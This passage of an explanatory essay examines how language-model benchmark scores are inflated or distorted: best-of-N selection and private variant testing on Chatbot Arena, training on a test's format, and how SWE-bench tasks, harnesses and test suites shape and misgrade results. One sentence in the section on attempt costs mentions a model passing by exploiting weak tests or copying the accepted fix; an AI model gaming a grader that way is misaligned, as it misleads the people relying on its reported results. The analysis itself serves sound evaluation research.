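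The chance that one draw falls below some value *z* is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all *N* do is Φ(z)ᴺ. The derivative of this expression is the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging *z* over that density gives the expected maximum:

m(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the normal density. The result is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten points, a developer who tests ten identical variants can expect to publish a score about 15 points too high, and one who tests 27 can expect about 20. Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts.

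Real variants also differ in ability. If their true abilities have a standard deviation τ around the average, the best published score exceeds that average by m(N)·√(τ² + s²). A share τ²/(τ² + s²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck. With τ at 15 points, *s* at 10 and 27 variants, the lead is about 36 points, of which 25 are real and 11 are luck. So the developer's chosen variant is better than the average one by the leaderboard's standard, but its score overstates the difference.

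### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) type any prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site looks well protected against gaming because it has no fixed set of questions and no answer key for a model to memorise.

The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. Each model has a strength π, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the familiar chess-style scale, which expresses strengths as ratings R, this becomes

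P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, leaving ties aside. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models with an impressive Arena result. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the model that earned the ranking was not the one Meta released to the public. A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using 2 million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

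The audit found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and could withdraw any whose score they disliked. To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their makers. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, one from the small company Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers, and Meta may look unusual because the period included one of its major launches. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

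#### How many points private testing is worth

Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage by drawing variants' scores from a distribution centred on 1,200 points and recording the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of the results, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. These figures cannot describe the same set-up, because by the formula above the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

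Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation was not evidence about the real site. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. A rough check supports the 11-point figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about six points, so the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14. Ties make the votes less noisy and would bring this gain closer to Arena's estimate.

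But Arena's estimate includes only the gain from luck, not the gain from choosing among variants that really differ. Arena regards the second gain as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is a reasonable account of what happens within one company, but it is less fair to a competitor who submits a single model, and "best" here means best liked by the people who vote on Arena.

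The researchers also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model made by the AI company Cohere, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise, since the confidence intervals, about 20 points either side, overlapped. That is correct, but it means noise alone can separate identical models by several places on a list that people read from the top down. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it was probably a real difference between the versions.

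#### Practising on the voters' prompts

Every battle also gives the companies involved a sample of what Arena's visitors ask. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, by the researchers' estimate, while 124 models with freely available weights shared 38.6%. Arena gives a similar share for open models, 40.9%. It objected to a different figure, 8.8%, which left out models such as Llama that publish their weights but are not fully open-source. Of the prompts that the researchers saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

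To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of time, with Arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at 30% and 49.9% at 70%. The same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so the Arena data did not improve their general knowledge.

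Arena pointed out that no human had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues relied on the 98.6% correlation between rankings on ArenaHard and rankings on Arena itself. However, that correlation is the kind of observed regularity that Goodhart warned about, and it might not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment gives good evidence that a modest amount of training on Arena data can double a win rate on Arena-style prompts when an AI is the judge, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement human voters would have noticed.

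Models that leave the site cause a less visible problem. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the organisers' public code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry method can compare two models that never faced each other in a battle, but only if conditions stay the same, and they changed on Arena. For example, the share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian and left early would have kept a score based mostly on English prompts.

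#### Who is arguing, and what Arena changed

Both sides have an interest in the result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Their paper discloses this, and its other contributors work at universities and a non-profit institute. Arena, defending its own product, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Neither side disputes that companies tested several variants in private and that the public saw scores only for the ones the companies released.

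LMArena (2025) addressed some of the criticisms in a policy issued on 27 May. Under it, all providers may test multiple variants. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. If a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score counts as "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes.

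The researchers had asked for stricter rules: a ban on withdrawing scores and a firm limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Under the May policy, a provider could still withdraw an unreleased model. A company that tests exactly ten variants avoids the label but still has the expected advantage of 1.54 standard deviations. If the published score averages new votes with 3,000 earlier ones, 2,000 new votes remove only 40% of the boost from luck.

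### Training for the type of question

Coaching on similar questions from other tests, the case Campbell left unresolved, has a close equivalent in AI. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models, which have had general training on text but no later tuning as assistants. It compared models from before and after November 2023 because around then developers began to report mixing question-and-answer material into general training, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

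With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.

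A further experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorised answers. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally don't show the model a list of options. The grader checks which possible answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with four listed options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut their lead there from about seven points to less than one. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily know more.

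Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect in a classroom. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores rise on two different tests, but each score becomes a worse predictor of the other. Among language models, such training can also change which ones appear best. The Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the extra training, but none of the three stood out afterwards.

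Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of training as malpractice. They compare it with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them, although outsiders can't easily do this with commercial models they can't retrain. A model that has worked through 600,000 mathematics problems may also really be better at mathematics, which would help users who need that.

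The table shows how gains from different sources would fare if somebody wrote new questions.

| Source of the gain | New questions, same format | New questions, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the luckiest of several equal variants | Disappears | Disappears |
| Training for the type of question | Remains | Shrinks or disappears |
| Training on the test's own answers | Mostly disappears | Disappears |

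Of the ways to inflate a score, only deliberate training on the answers is plainly cheating. Developers can also train on the answers by accident if the text they collect from the web includes them. Fresh questions are the usual defence against leaked answers, but they don't remove the advantage of training on a benchmark's format. They also don't help in a case like Llama 4, where the score may have been accurate but belonged to a different model.

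### Why ImageNet survived years of reuse

Constant competition over a single test set should in theory ruin it, even if no answers leak, because developers keep the changes that raise the score and drop the others. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated queries to the same held-out questions as a separate route by which information about a test reaches a model. ImageNet went through years of this. When Benjamin Recht and three colleagues rebuilt its test set, accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models survived, as the opening section described. If competition had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since their designers had the most past results to learn from, but they generally lost the least. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

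The best-of-*N* calculation helps to explain this result. Researchers usually tested on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. At 75% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 0.19 percentage points, and the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points by chance. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the luckiest of just ten models would gain about three. These gains are upper limits, because similar models tend to fail on the same items, so their scores differ less by chance.

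ImageNet also came with its own training pictures, and most competitors used them. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and can choose it with the benchmark in mind. So the ImageNet result is good evidence that picking winners on a large test set does little harm to the ranking, but it doesn't show that a ranking is reliable when some competitors have prepared for the test more than others. Qwen 1.5's lead over Llama 2 and Pythia vanished once all three had the same practice, which suggests that unequal preparation can distort a ranking.

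### What an attempt costs

Short questions are easy to optimise for because each attempt takes little computation. A developer can run a model through the 164 problems of HumanEval many times during training and keep whichever version does best. Practice material is also plentiful. The 100,000 multiple-choice questions used to remove the gap on MMLU came from existing benchmarks, and training on them took very little computation compared with the models' original training.

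Repository-level tasks cost more to build and run than short questions. Somebody has to set up a working copy of the project with its tests, and an agent may read files, edit them and run programs dozens of times before it submits a patch. Suppose an attempt at a short question costs one cent and an attempt at a repository task costs one dollar. Testing 27 variants on 500 items would then cost $135 for the questions and $13,500 for the repository tasks. The higher price might stop a university group, but it would hardly matter to a company that spends millions on training a model. Expensive tasks may therefore reduce the total amount of optimisation while giving the richest competitors a bigger advantage.

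High costs also give benchmark designers a reason to use fewer tasks, which makes scores depend more on luck. For models that solve about half the tasks, luck can raise the top score among ten equally capable variants by up to 3.4 points on a set of 500 tasks and up to 11 points on a set of 50. Developers can also train models for the format of realistic tasks. If a benchmark always supplies an issue and grades the patch with tests, a developer who automates the setup can produce large numbers of practice tasks of the same type.

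The better argument for repository-level tasks is that work to raise scores on them is more likely to make models useful. A model can improve on multiple-choice tests by learning how to handle a list of options, which does not help the nurse whose night shift shows as minus 16 hours. To score higher on real issues, it usually has to get better at finding and repairing faults in unfamiliar code, unless it can get past the grader more easily, for example by exploiting a weak test or copying the accepted fix.

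## How SWE-bench turns repository history into tasks

Open-source projects have been producing realistic programming tasks for years as a by-product. When a project merges a fix, its public history keeps the user's report of the problem, the code before and after the change, and often a new test for the fault. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks built from such fixes. For each task, Jimenez and colleagues hid the fix and the tests from a language model, asked it to write its own fix, and used the tests to check whether that fix worked.

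### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The researchers started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023. They preferred popular projects because these tend to have clear rules for contributors and thorough tests. The 12 projects in the benchmark include Django (for building websites), Matplotlib (for drawing charts) and SymPy (for algebra). The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from the projects' repositories on GitHub.

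SWE-bench kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed a test file. Software applied these filters automatically. It looked for phrases such as "fixes #24" in the pull request's text and for words such as "test" in the paths of the changed files. This left 11,407 candidates, about one in eight of the original pull requests.

For each candidate, the researchers separated the edits to test files from the other edits, which became the reference patch. The issue text shown to the model excluded comments posted after work on the fix had begun, because these might give away the solution.

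Old code often needs old versions of other software, so the researchers then set up an environment by hand for each release of each project. They added the new tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the reference patch and ran them again. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran, and at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. Roughly half the candidates failed to install or run. To avoid false failures like the one in the time-sheet example, they also dropped tasks whose tests seemed to call a function or class that the reference patch had introduced. This left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

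These filters determine what kind of work the benchmark contains. The time-sheet fix would qualify because the developer linked it to the nurse's issue and wrote a test. It would not qualify if the developer had made it in response to a phone call rather than an issue, or had not added a test. Brand and Denain point out that requiring changed tests favours small, isolated bugs.

The share of candidates that passed the filters also varied by project. Requests, a small library for fetching web pages, had 44 of 84 candidates pass, while the astronomy library Astropy had 95 of 1,016. Django ended up with 850 tasks and the web framework Flask with 11, so Django counts about 77 times as much as Flask in the overall score.

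The process needs little human judgement, so researchers can repeat it on newer pull requests or other projects. Jimenez and colleagues dropped the requirement for tests and collected 19,000 training examples from 37 other repositories.

### One task from issue to grade

One Astropy task concerns QDP, a text format for data tables. A user reported that Astropy accepted QDP commands only in uppercase, as in READ SERR 1 2, although the QDP program itself accepts either case. People often type these files by hand, so the user wanted Astropy to accept both. The report included a two-line file with the command in lowercase, the steps to load it, and the error message. It also named the part of Astropy that reads QDP files, which helps considerably in a codebase of about 800,000 lines.

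The reference patch replaces two lines in one file. Astropy identifies each line of a QDP file by comparing it with a pattern, and the first edit makes that comparison ignore case. The second edit makes Astropy recognise "no" as well as "NO" as the marker for a missing value. The user had complained about commands but had not mentioned missing values, so the developer had to think slightly beyond the report.

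Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, and showed it the right file. Claude 2 found the pattern and changed its uppercase letters to lowercase. The change made lowercase commands match but broke uppercase commands, which had always worked.

To grade such a patch, the software restores the old code, adds the project's new tests, applies the model's patch, and runs the test files that the original pull request changed. Let F be the set of fail-to-pass tests and R the set of regression tests, meaning those that passed both before and after the reference patch. The score of a patch *p* is then

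score(p) = 1 if *p* applies and every test in F ∪ R passes, and 0 otherwise.

A test that does not run counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. If a patch is badly formatted, the software attempts a simple repair before rejecting it. Tests that failed even with the reference patch don't count. The benchmark score, called "% resolved", is the percentage of tasks that score 1. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test and eight regression tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the regression tests, so it scored 0.

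Given the right files for every task, Claude 2 wrote 136 patches that passed all the fail-to-pass tests, which check the requested behaviour, but 26 of those patches broke something that had worked before. Without regression tests, SWE-bench would have accepted all 136 instead of 110.

### Which parts of the job the task includes

The table lists kinds of work that short questions leave out and how much of each a SWE-bench task includes. The code figures exclude test files.

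| Kind of work | Included in SWE-bench? |
|---|---|
| Making sense of a complaint | Partly: issues average 195 words, and many explain how to reproduce the fault |
| Finding the relevant code | Yes: codebases average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files |
| Fitting a change into existing code | Yes: reference patches average 32.8 lines in 1.7 files |
| Leaving everything else working | As far as the tests reach: the median task has 51 regression tests |
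| Judging when the fix is complete | Yes: the model cannot see the tests that will grade it |
| Noticing the problem | No: a user has already reported it |
| Asking the user or a colleague | No |
| Choosing between designs | Rarely |
| Satisfying a reviewer | No |

A few very large tasks pull the averages up. The largest reference patch changes 5,888 lines, but the median one changes about 15, usually within a single function. Tasks have 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, but the median is one. In a typical task, a single test checks whether the model has done what the user asked, and the other 51 check that it hasn't broken existing behavior.

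Regression tests can cover some of a real project's unwritten requirements, but only those that somebody has turned into a test. If no test in the time-sheet program checks the payroll clerk's swapped entries, a patch that ruins those records will pass.

The lack of dialogue matters most when an issue is ambiguous. A developer unsure whether the Astropy user also wanted a lowercase "no" could have asked, but a model has to guess. A feature request may also allow several sensible solutions, but the project's developers wrote their tests for the one they chose. Some issues rely on images, which the models of 2023 could not see in this benchmark. Almost a third of the Matplotlib tasks include an image, often because the complaint is about how a chart looks.

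Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a method crashed when given true-or-false values. Claude 2 wrote a new function to convert the values to numbers. The reference patch got the same result by using an option in an existing function. Both versions pass the tests, but a maintainer reviewing the code might well have asked for the second. The researchers acknowledge that tests alone can't guarantee good code, because models' solutions are often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

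### The results of 2023

A codebase of 438,000 lines was far too long for any model of 2023 to read at once, so in the first experiments a standard keyword search picked the files that best matched the words of the issue. The model received those files and the issue in one prompt and had to reply with a finished patch. It could not open other files or run any code.

Under these conditions, Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks, while ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. When the researchers raised the text limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the search found an average of 51% of the necessary files instead of 30%, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. The model was apparently poor at picking out the relevant lines from a longer text.

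To test how much of the difficulty came from finding the right code, the researchers also gave models only the files that the reference patch changes. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%. When they cut those files down to the lines that needed changing, plus 15 lines on either side, it rose to 5.9%. Better searching could therefore have tripled the score, but Claude 2 still failed 94% of the tasks when it was shown almost exactly where to make the changes.

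Part of the failure was clerical. A patch must follow a strict format, with file names, line numbers and a plus or minus sign before each changed line. With the keyword search, only 43.1% of Claude 2's patches were usable at all, and 4.6% of the usable ones passed the tests:

0.431 × 0.046 ≈ 0.020.

With the right files, 62.8% of the patches applied and 7.6% of those resolved the issue, for an overall score of 4.8%. Perfect formatting would have raised the score, but it would have stayed below 8% if the extra patches had been no better than the rest.

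The same model scored much higher on short questions. Anthropic's *Claude 2*, which announced the model in July 2023, gives its HumanEval score as 71.2%, up from 56.0% for the previous version. A reader who used that score to estimate how often Claude 2 could fix a real bug would have guessed 36 times too high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because HumanEval required no special format and included everything relevant in the prompt. A programmer would also do badly if they had to repair Django after seeing only a few files chosen by somebody else, without being able to run the code.

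### What the harness contributes

A harness removes this handicap. The best-known early one is *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), from several of the SWE-bench researchers. It gives a model a small set of commands for searching a repository, viewing a file, editing it and running programs. The model issues one command, sees the result and decides on the next. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of SWE-bench with the keyword-search method and 12.47% with SWE-agent.

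Results on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes, separate two sources of this gain. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of the tasks with keyword search, 11% when it could type commands into an ordinary Linux command line, and 18% with SWE-agent. A little over half of the improvement came from letting the model run commands and see the results, and the rest came from tools that suited it better. The average cost of a resolved task rose from $0.13 with keyword search to $1.67 with SWE-agent.

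Details of these tools had large effects. SWE-agent shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and showing the whole file reduced the score from 18% to 12.7%. Its editing command rejects changes that contain certain basic errors and prompts the model to try again. Without a dedicated editing command, the score fell to 10.3%. One search tool, modelled on those in programs for human developers, showed matches one at a time. The model scored 12% with it and 15.7% with no special search tool, because it tended to page through every match until it exhausted its budget or context window. With 300 tasks, the standard error of a score near 18% is about two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the larger ones are less likely to be.

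SWE-agent also allows a fairer comparison with short questions. Yang and colleagues tested it on HumanEvalFix, which asks the model to repair short faulty functions. Using SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 87.7% of the Python functions and resolved 12.47% of SWE-bench. Both benchmarks ask for repairs, and the model could run code in both, so the clumsy set-up of 2023 cannot explain the 75-point gap. Most of it must come from the repository tasks themselves, including the size of the codebase, the vaguer descriptions and the tests that check that existing behaviour still works.

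The harness can change which model scores higher. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo with keyword search (3.79% to 1.31%) but trailed it with SWE-agent (10.46% to 12.47%). The researchers had developed SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given that model an advantage. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a buyer who plans to use the model with other tools should expect a different result.

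Harnesses differ in how much freedom they give the model. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, distinguishes agents from fixed workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance: find the faulty code, write several patches, test them and choose one. Fixed workflows are easier to control and waste less effort on exploration, but they depend on how well the programmer planned the steps. Many of the best systems combine the two.

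Brand and Denain collected models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, a fixed workflow. Claude 3.7 scored 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom harness. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a version of its R1 model with Agentless, while Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools, partly because some models often failed to call those tools correctly. Some harnesses produce several patches and submit the most promising one. Brand and Denain recommend using the single-attempt score because it is closer to what users of a coding assistant experience.

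On these figures, changing the harness can change a model's score by 8 to 25 points, but GPT-4o in its better harness still scored 29 points below Claude 3.7 in its worse one. Harnesses account for most of the first jump, from about 1% to 12%, and for a smaller share of the rise after that. The contributions of harness and model can't be separated exactly, because developers also train their models to work well with particular harnesses. For example, a model that has learned to use a command line gains more from having one.

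### The rise to 96%

The table shows scores from the first experiments to July 2026. The first two scores are for the full benchmark, and the rest are for the Verified subset, which has clearer tasks. Part of the jump between 2024 and 2025 therefore comes from the change of tasks.

| Date | System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | Full set | 1.96% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | Full set | 12.47% |
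| Spring 2025 | Augment Agent | Verified | 65.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 96.0% |

The figure for Augment Agent, a commercial coding tool, comes from *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a paper by ByteDance's research group Seed. Progress then appeared to slow. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) reports that five successive results from Anthropic rose from 72.7% to 81.42% over nine months. The last was also for Claude Opus 4.6 but used a modified prompt, which shows that wording alone can raise a score by more than half a point.

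The next gain was much larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. A commenter in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%. The number of failed tasks fell from 96 to about 30. The commenter had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. By July, however, the company had made Claude Opus 5 generally available, and Polinder (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic*, gives its score as 96.0%.

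Those last two models differ by about ten tasks out of 500. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gap is too small to rank them reliably. The benchmark could easily separate the models of 2024 and 2025, but it is now largely saturated, as HumanEval was before it.

Comparisons over time also depend on who ran the test and how. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, environments and limits on text length in February 2026. Scores improved significantly when it retested key models, and its main chart no longer shows the older results by default. A chart that combined the old and new scores would make part of that improvement look like progress in the models.

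### What 500 solved issues would amount to

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so a score of 96% does not show that a model can do nearly all of a programmer's work. Brand and Denain's June 2025 analysis of the tasks draws on annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase. The annotators put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three of the 500 at more than four hours. The reference patches are also longer for the tasks with longer estimates, averaging five changed lines for the shortest group, 14 for the next and 50 for tasks of one to four hours.

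The time estimates may be too low. When METR asked engineers to fix six of the issues, the four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues are too few to correct the whole scale, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. That familiarity made a large difference when METR timed contractors and maintainers on its own software. The time a model saves a company therefore depends on who would otherwise do the work, since a bug that takes a maintainer 15 minutes might take a newcomer most of a morning.

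The tasks also lack variety. In an analysis that Brand and Denain cite, Amazon classified 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and over 80% come from the five largest projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have probably been trained on a lot of code from these projects, and perhaps on the fixes themselves, so they may do worse on a company's private code of similar difficulty.

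A common criticism from other researchers is that some issues already suggest a solution, which makes the task too easy. Brand and Denain consider this less serious because users of open-source software often suggest fixes, and many projects explicitly ask for them. A benchmark without such hints would be harder but less like the work it represents. This is a fair defence of the tasks' realism, but it also means that some successes require less diagnosis than "fixed a real bug" implies.

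Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that saturation of the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. Scores have since reached that point. Even if every success is genuine, the claim covers only well-described faults in one programming language, not the design of new systems or much of the larger development work that engineers do.

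### Other programming languages

Dependence on Python is the easiest of these limits to test, because researchers can apply the same method to repositories in other languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* did this for Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Like SWE-bench, it collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files, drawing them from well-maintained projects with automated tests. It then ran each project's full test suite three times: on the old code, with the new tests added, and with both the new tests and the fix. SWE-bench had run only the relevant test files. The extra runs helped to discard any pull request whose fix broke a test, and to track tests that disappeared or were skipped. Sixty-eight paid annotators with experience in the relevant language then reviewed the 2,456 remaining candidates and approved 1,632.

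Models from early 2025 did better on issues with longer descriptions. Their success rate dropped sharply when the reference patch was longer than 600 tokens or touched more than one file. Some of the differences between languages may be differences between projects, because 397 of the 428 Go tasks come from GitHub's command-line tool and 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks come from the web framework Svelte. The builders also released 4,723 tasks made the same way for training models through reinforcement learning.

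By 2026, strong results were no longer confined to Python. Claude Mythos Preview resolved 87.3% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a separate set of about 300 tasks in nine languages, according to online notes by the GitHub user hugobowne. Opus 4.6 had resolved 77.8%. On SWE-bench Multimodal, where issues include screenshots or design sketches, Mythos Preview scored 59.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 27.1%. Both sets differ from Verified in more than language and pictures, so the gaps don't exactly measure the effect of either one. But a model that was good only at Django probably wouldn't have reached 87% across nine languages. Issues that depend on how something looks were still much harder for Mythos Preview than issues that could be described in words.

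## How test suites misgrade repository tasks

SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests, but developers wrote those tests for a narrower purpose. The developer who fixed the time-sheet program wrote her test to confirm that her own fix worked and to warn the project if somebody later undid it. She had no reason to consider other fixes, right or wrong, because a maintainer would read her patch before merging it. A benchmark keeps the test but omits the maintainer's review, so the test alone determines whether a patch passes, even one its author never imagined. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit by OpenAI, gives this as the reason tests from pull requests are often too strict. They can also be too lenient, and many are both.

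### How errors in both directions change a score

Let *p* be the true share of a model's patches that are correct. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of its wrong patches that the tests accept, and *b* the false-failure rate, the share of its correct patches that they reject. Then

observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The first term counts correct patches that pass, and the second counts wrong patches that pass. Suppose *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%. A model that is right on 60% of tasks scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. A model that is right on 80% scores 66%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14.

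Rearranging the formula gives a + p(1 − a − b), so grading errors multiply every gap between models by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 here. A perfect model would score 80%, and a model that never wrote a correct patch would score 10%. At these rates, the two kinds of error cancel out for a model that is right a third of the time, so its score is accurate. Weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low.

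The ranking of the models is reliable only if the error rates are the same for all of them. If the tests rejected 5% of the first model's correct patches and 30% of the second's, the first would score 61% and the second 58%. Such differences are plausible, because a model that follows a project's conventions is more likely to use the function name or error message that a test requires. Repeating the benchmark doesn't help much, because a test that requires a particular name rejects the same correct patch every time, so the error doesn't average out as random noise does.

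### The making of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but it found that some of the tasks were close to impossible. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had filed an issue saying that a function accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it, and asking whether he was missing something. The issue does not say whether the option should be made to work or removed. The project's developers decided to retire it, and their test checks for a warning with an exact wording, including two version numbers. They settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, but a model sees only the issue.

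To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one developer removed the task. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as it could of those estimated to take over an hour and picking the rest at random.

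A rule that lets any one of three reviewers remove a task also discards many good ones. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks by mistake, the rule would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks it kept, so the 61.1% probably overstates how many of the original tests were unfair.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified contains a larger share of quick fixes, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed tasks that no model could fairly pass.

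The review covered false passes much less thoroughly. The developers rated whether tests would reject good patches, but they had no scale for whether tests would accept bad ones and could only mention this in a box for other comments. In the formula's terms, OpenAI set out to reduce *b* and did little to reduce *a*.

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the results. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had faults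 in the tests or the description serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced details of one particular solution. An example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. One of its components draws diagrams of programs, and a user wanted these to include type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new test file imports it by name, although the issue never mentions that name. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and the test file stops before checking any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks like this automatically when they built SWE-bench, but their filter missed this one, as did the human reviewers of 2024.

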